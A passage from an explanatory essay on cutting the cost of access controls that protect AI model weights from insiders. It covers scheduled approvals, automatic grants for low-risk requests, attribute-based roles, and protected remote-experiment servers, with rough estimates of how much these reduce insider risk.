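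Other people ask for more time than they need. An engineer who requests eight hours for a 20-minute job avoids filing a second request if something goes wrong, but she has access for 24 times as long as necessary. Microsoft's researchers did the same thing to an extreme when they renewed the storage link until 2051. Companies can detect overlong requests by comparing how long each grant lasted with how long the person used it.

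### Designs that cost less

Scheduling approvals in advance removes much of the waiting. The engineer who copies weights twice a month usually knows a day ahead when she will do it, so a colleague can approve the request the afternoon before and the permission can start on time. The company can give a long job its own machine identity, with a permission that ends when the job finishes, so the researcher doesn't need to hold the permission herself or renew it overnight.

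Human approval is also more useful when companies require it less often. Software could immediately grant two hours of read access to one project's test results if the request matched an open ticket, while a person would still have to approve requests to copy weights, change safeguards or alter who has access. Approvers would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

A company can limit the number of roles by basing access on facts it already records, such as a person's project, duty and current assignment. One rule that lets people read their own project's training data can replace ten nearly identical roles. But a mistake in the project list then gives people the wrong access, so whoever edits the list needs the same supervision as an access administrator.

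The largest saving would probably come from letting researchers run experiments on a protected server, like the one in RAND's example, instead of giving them direct access to the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, already lets researchers use its NNsight software to examine and alter a large model's internal calculations on remote computers. This shows that the method is practical for research but not that it is secure, because the project built the system to share expensive hardware and the models it hosts have public weights. A company protecting secret weights would have to add output limits.

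If 35 of the forty engineers could do all their work through such an interface, only five would need to be eligible to copy weights. If those five still made three requests each per month, the total would fall from 1,440 a year to 180. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least one eligible engineer is corrupt would fall from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. Once the interface exists, this rule could improve both security and convenience, whereas most access rules trade one for the other.

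Building the server takes skilled engineers away from other work, and the people who run it become some of the most powerful insiders in the company. Some work will still need full access, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about how disruptive output limits would be. A company could measure the disruption by moving one team at a time to the server and recording how many experiments the team completes, how long it waits and how often it asks for direct access. If the company chose the order at random, it would also have the beginnings of a controlled study.
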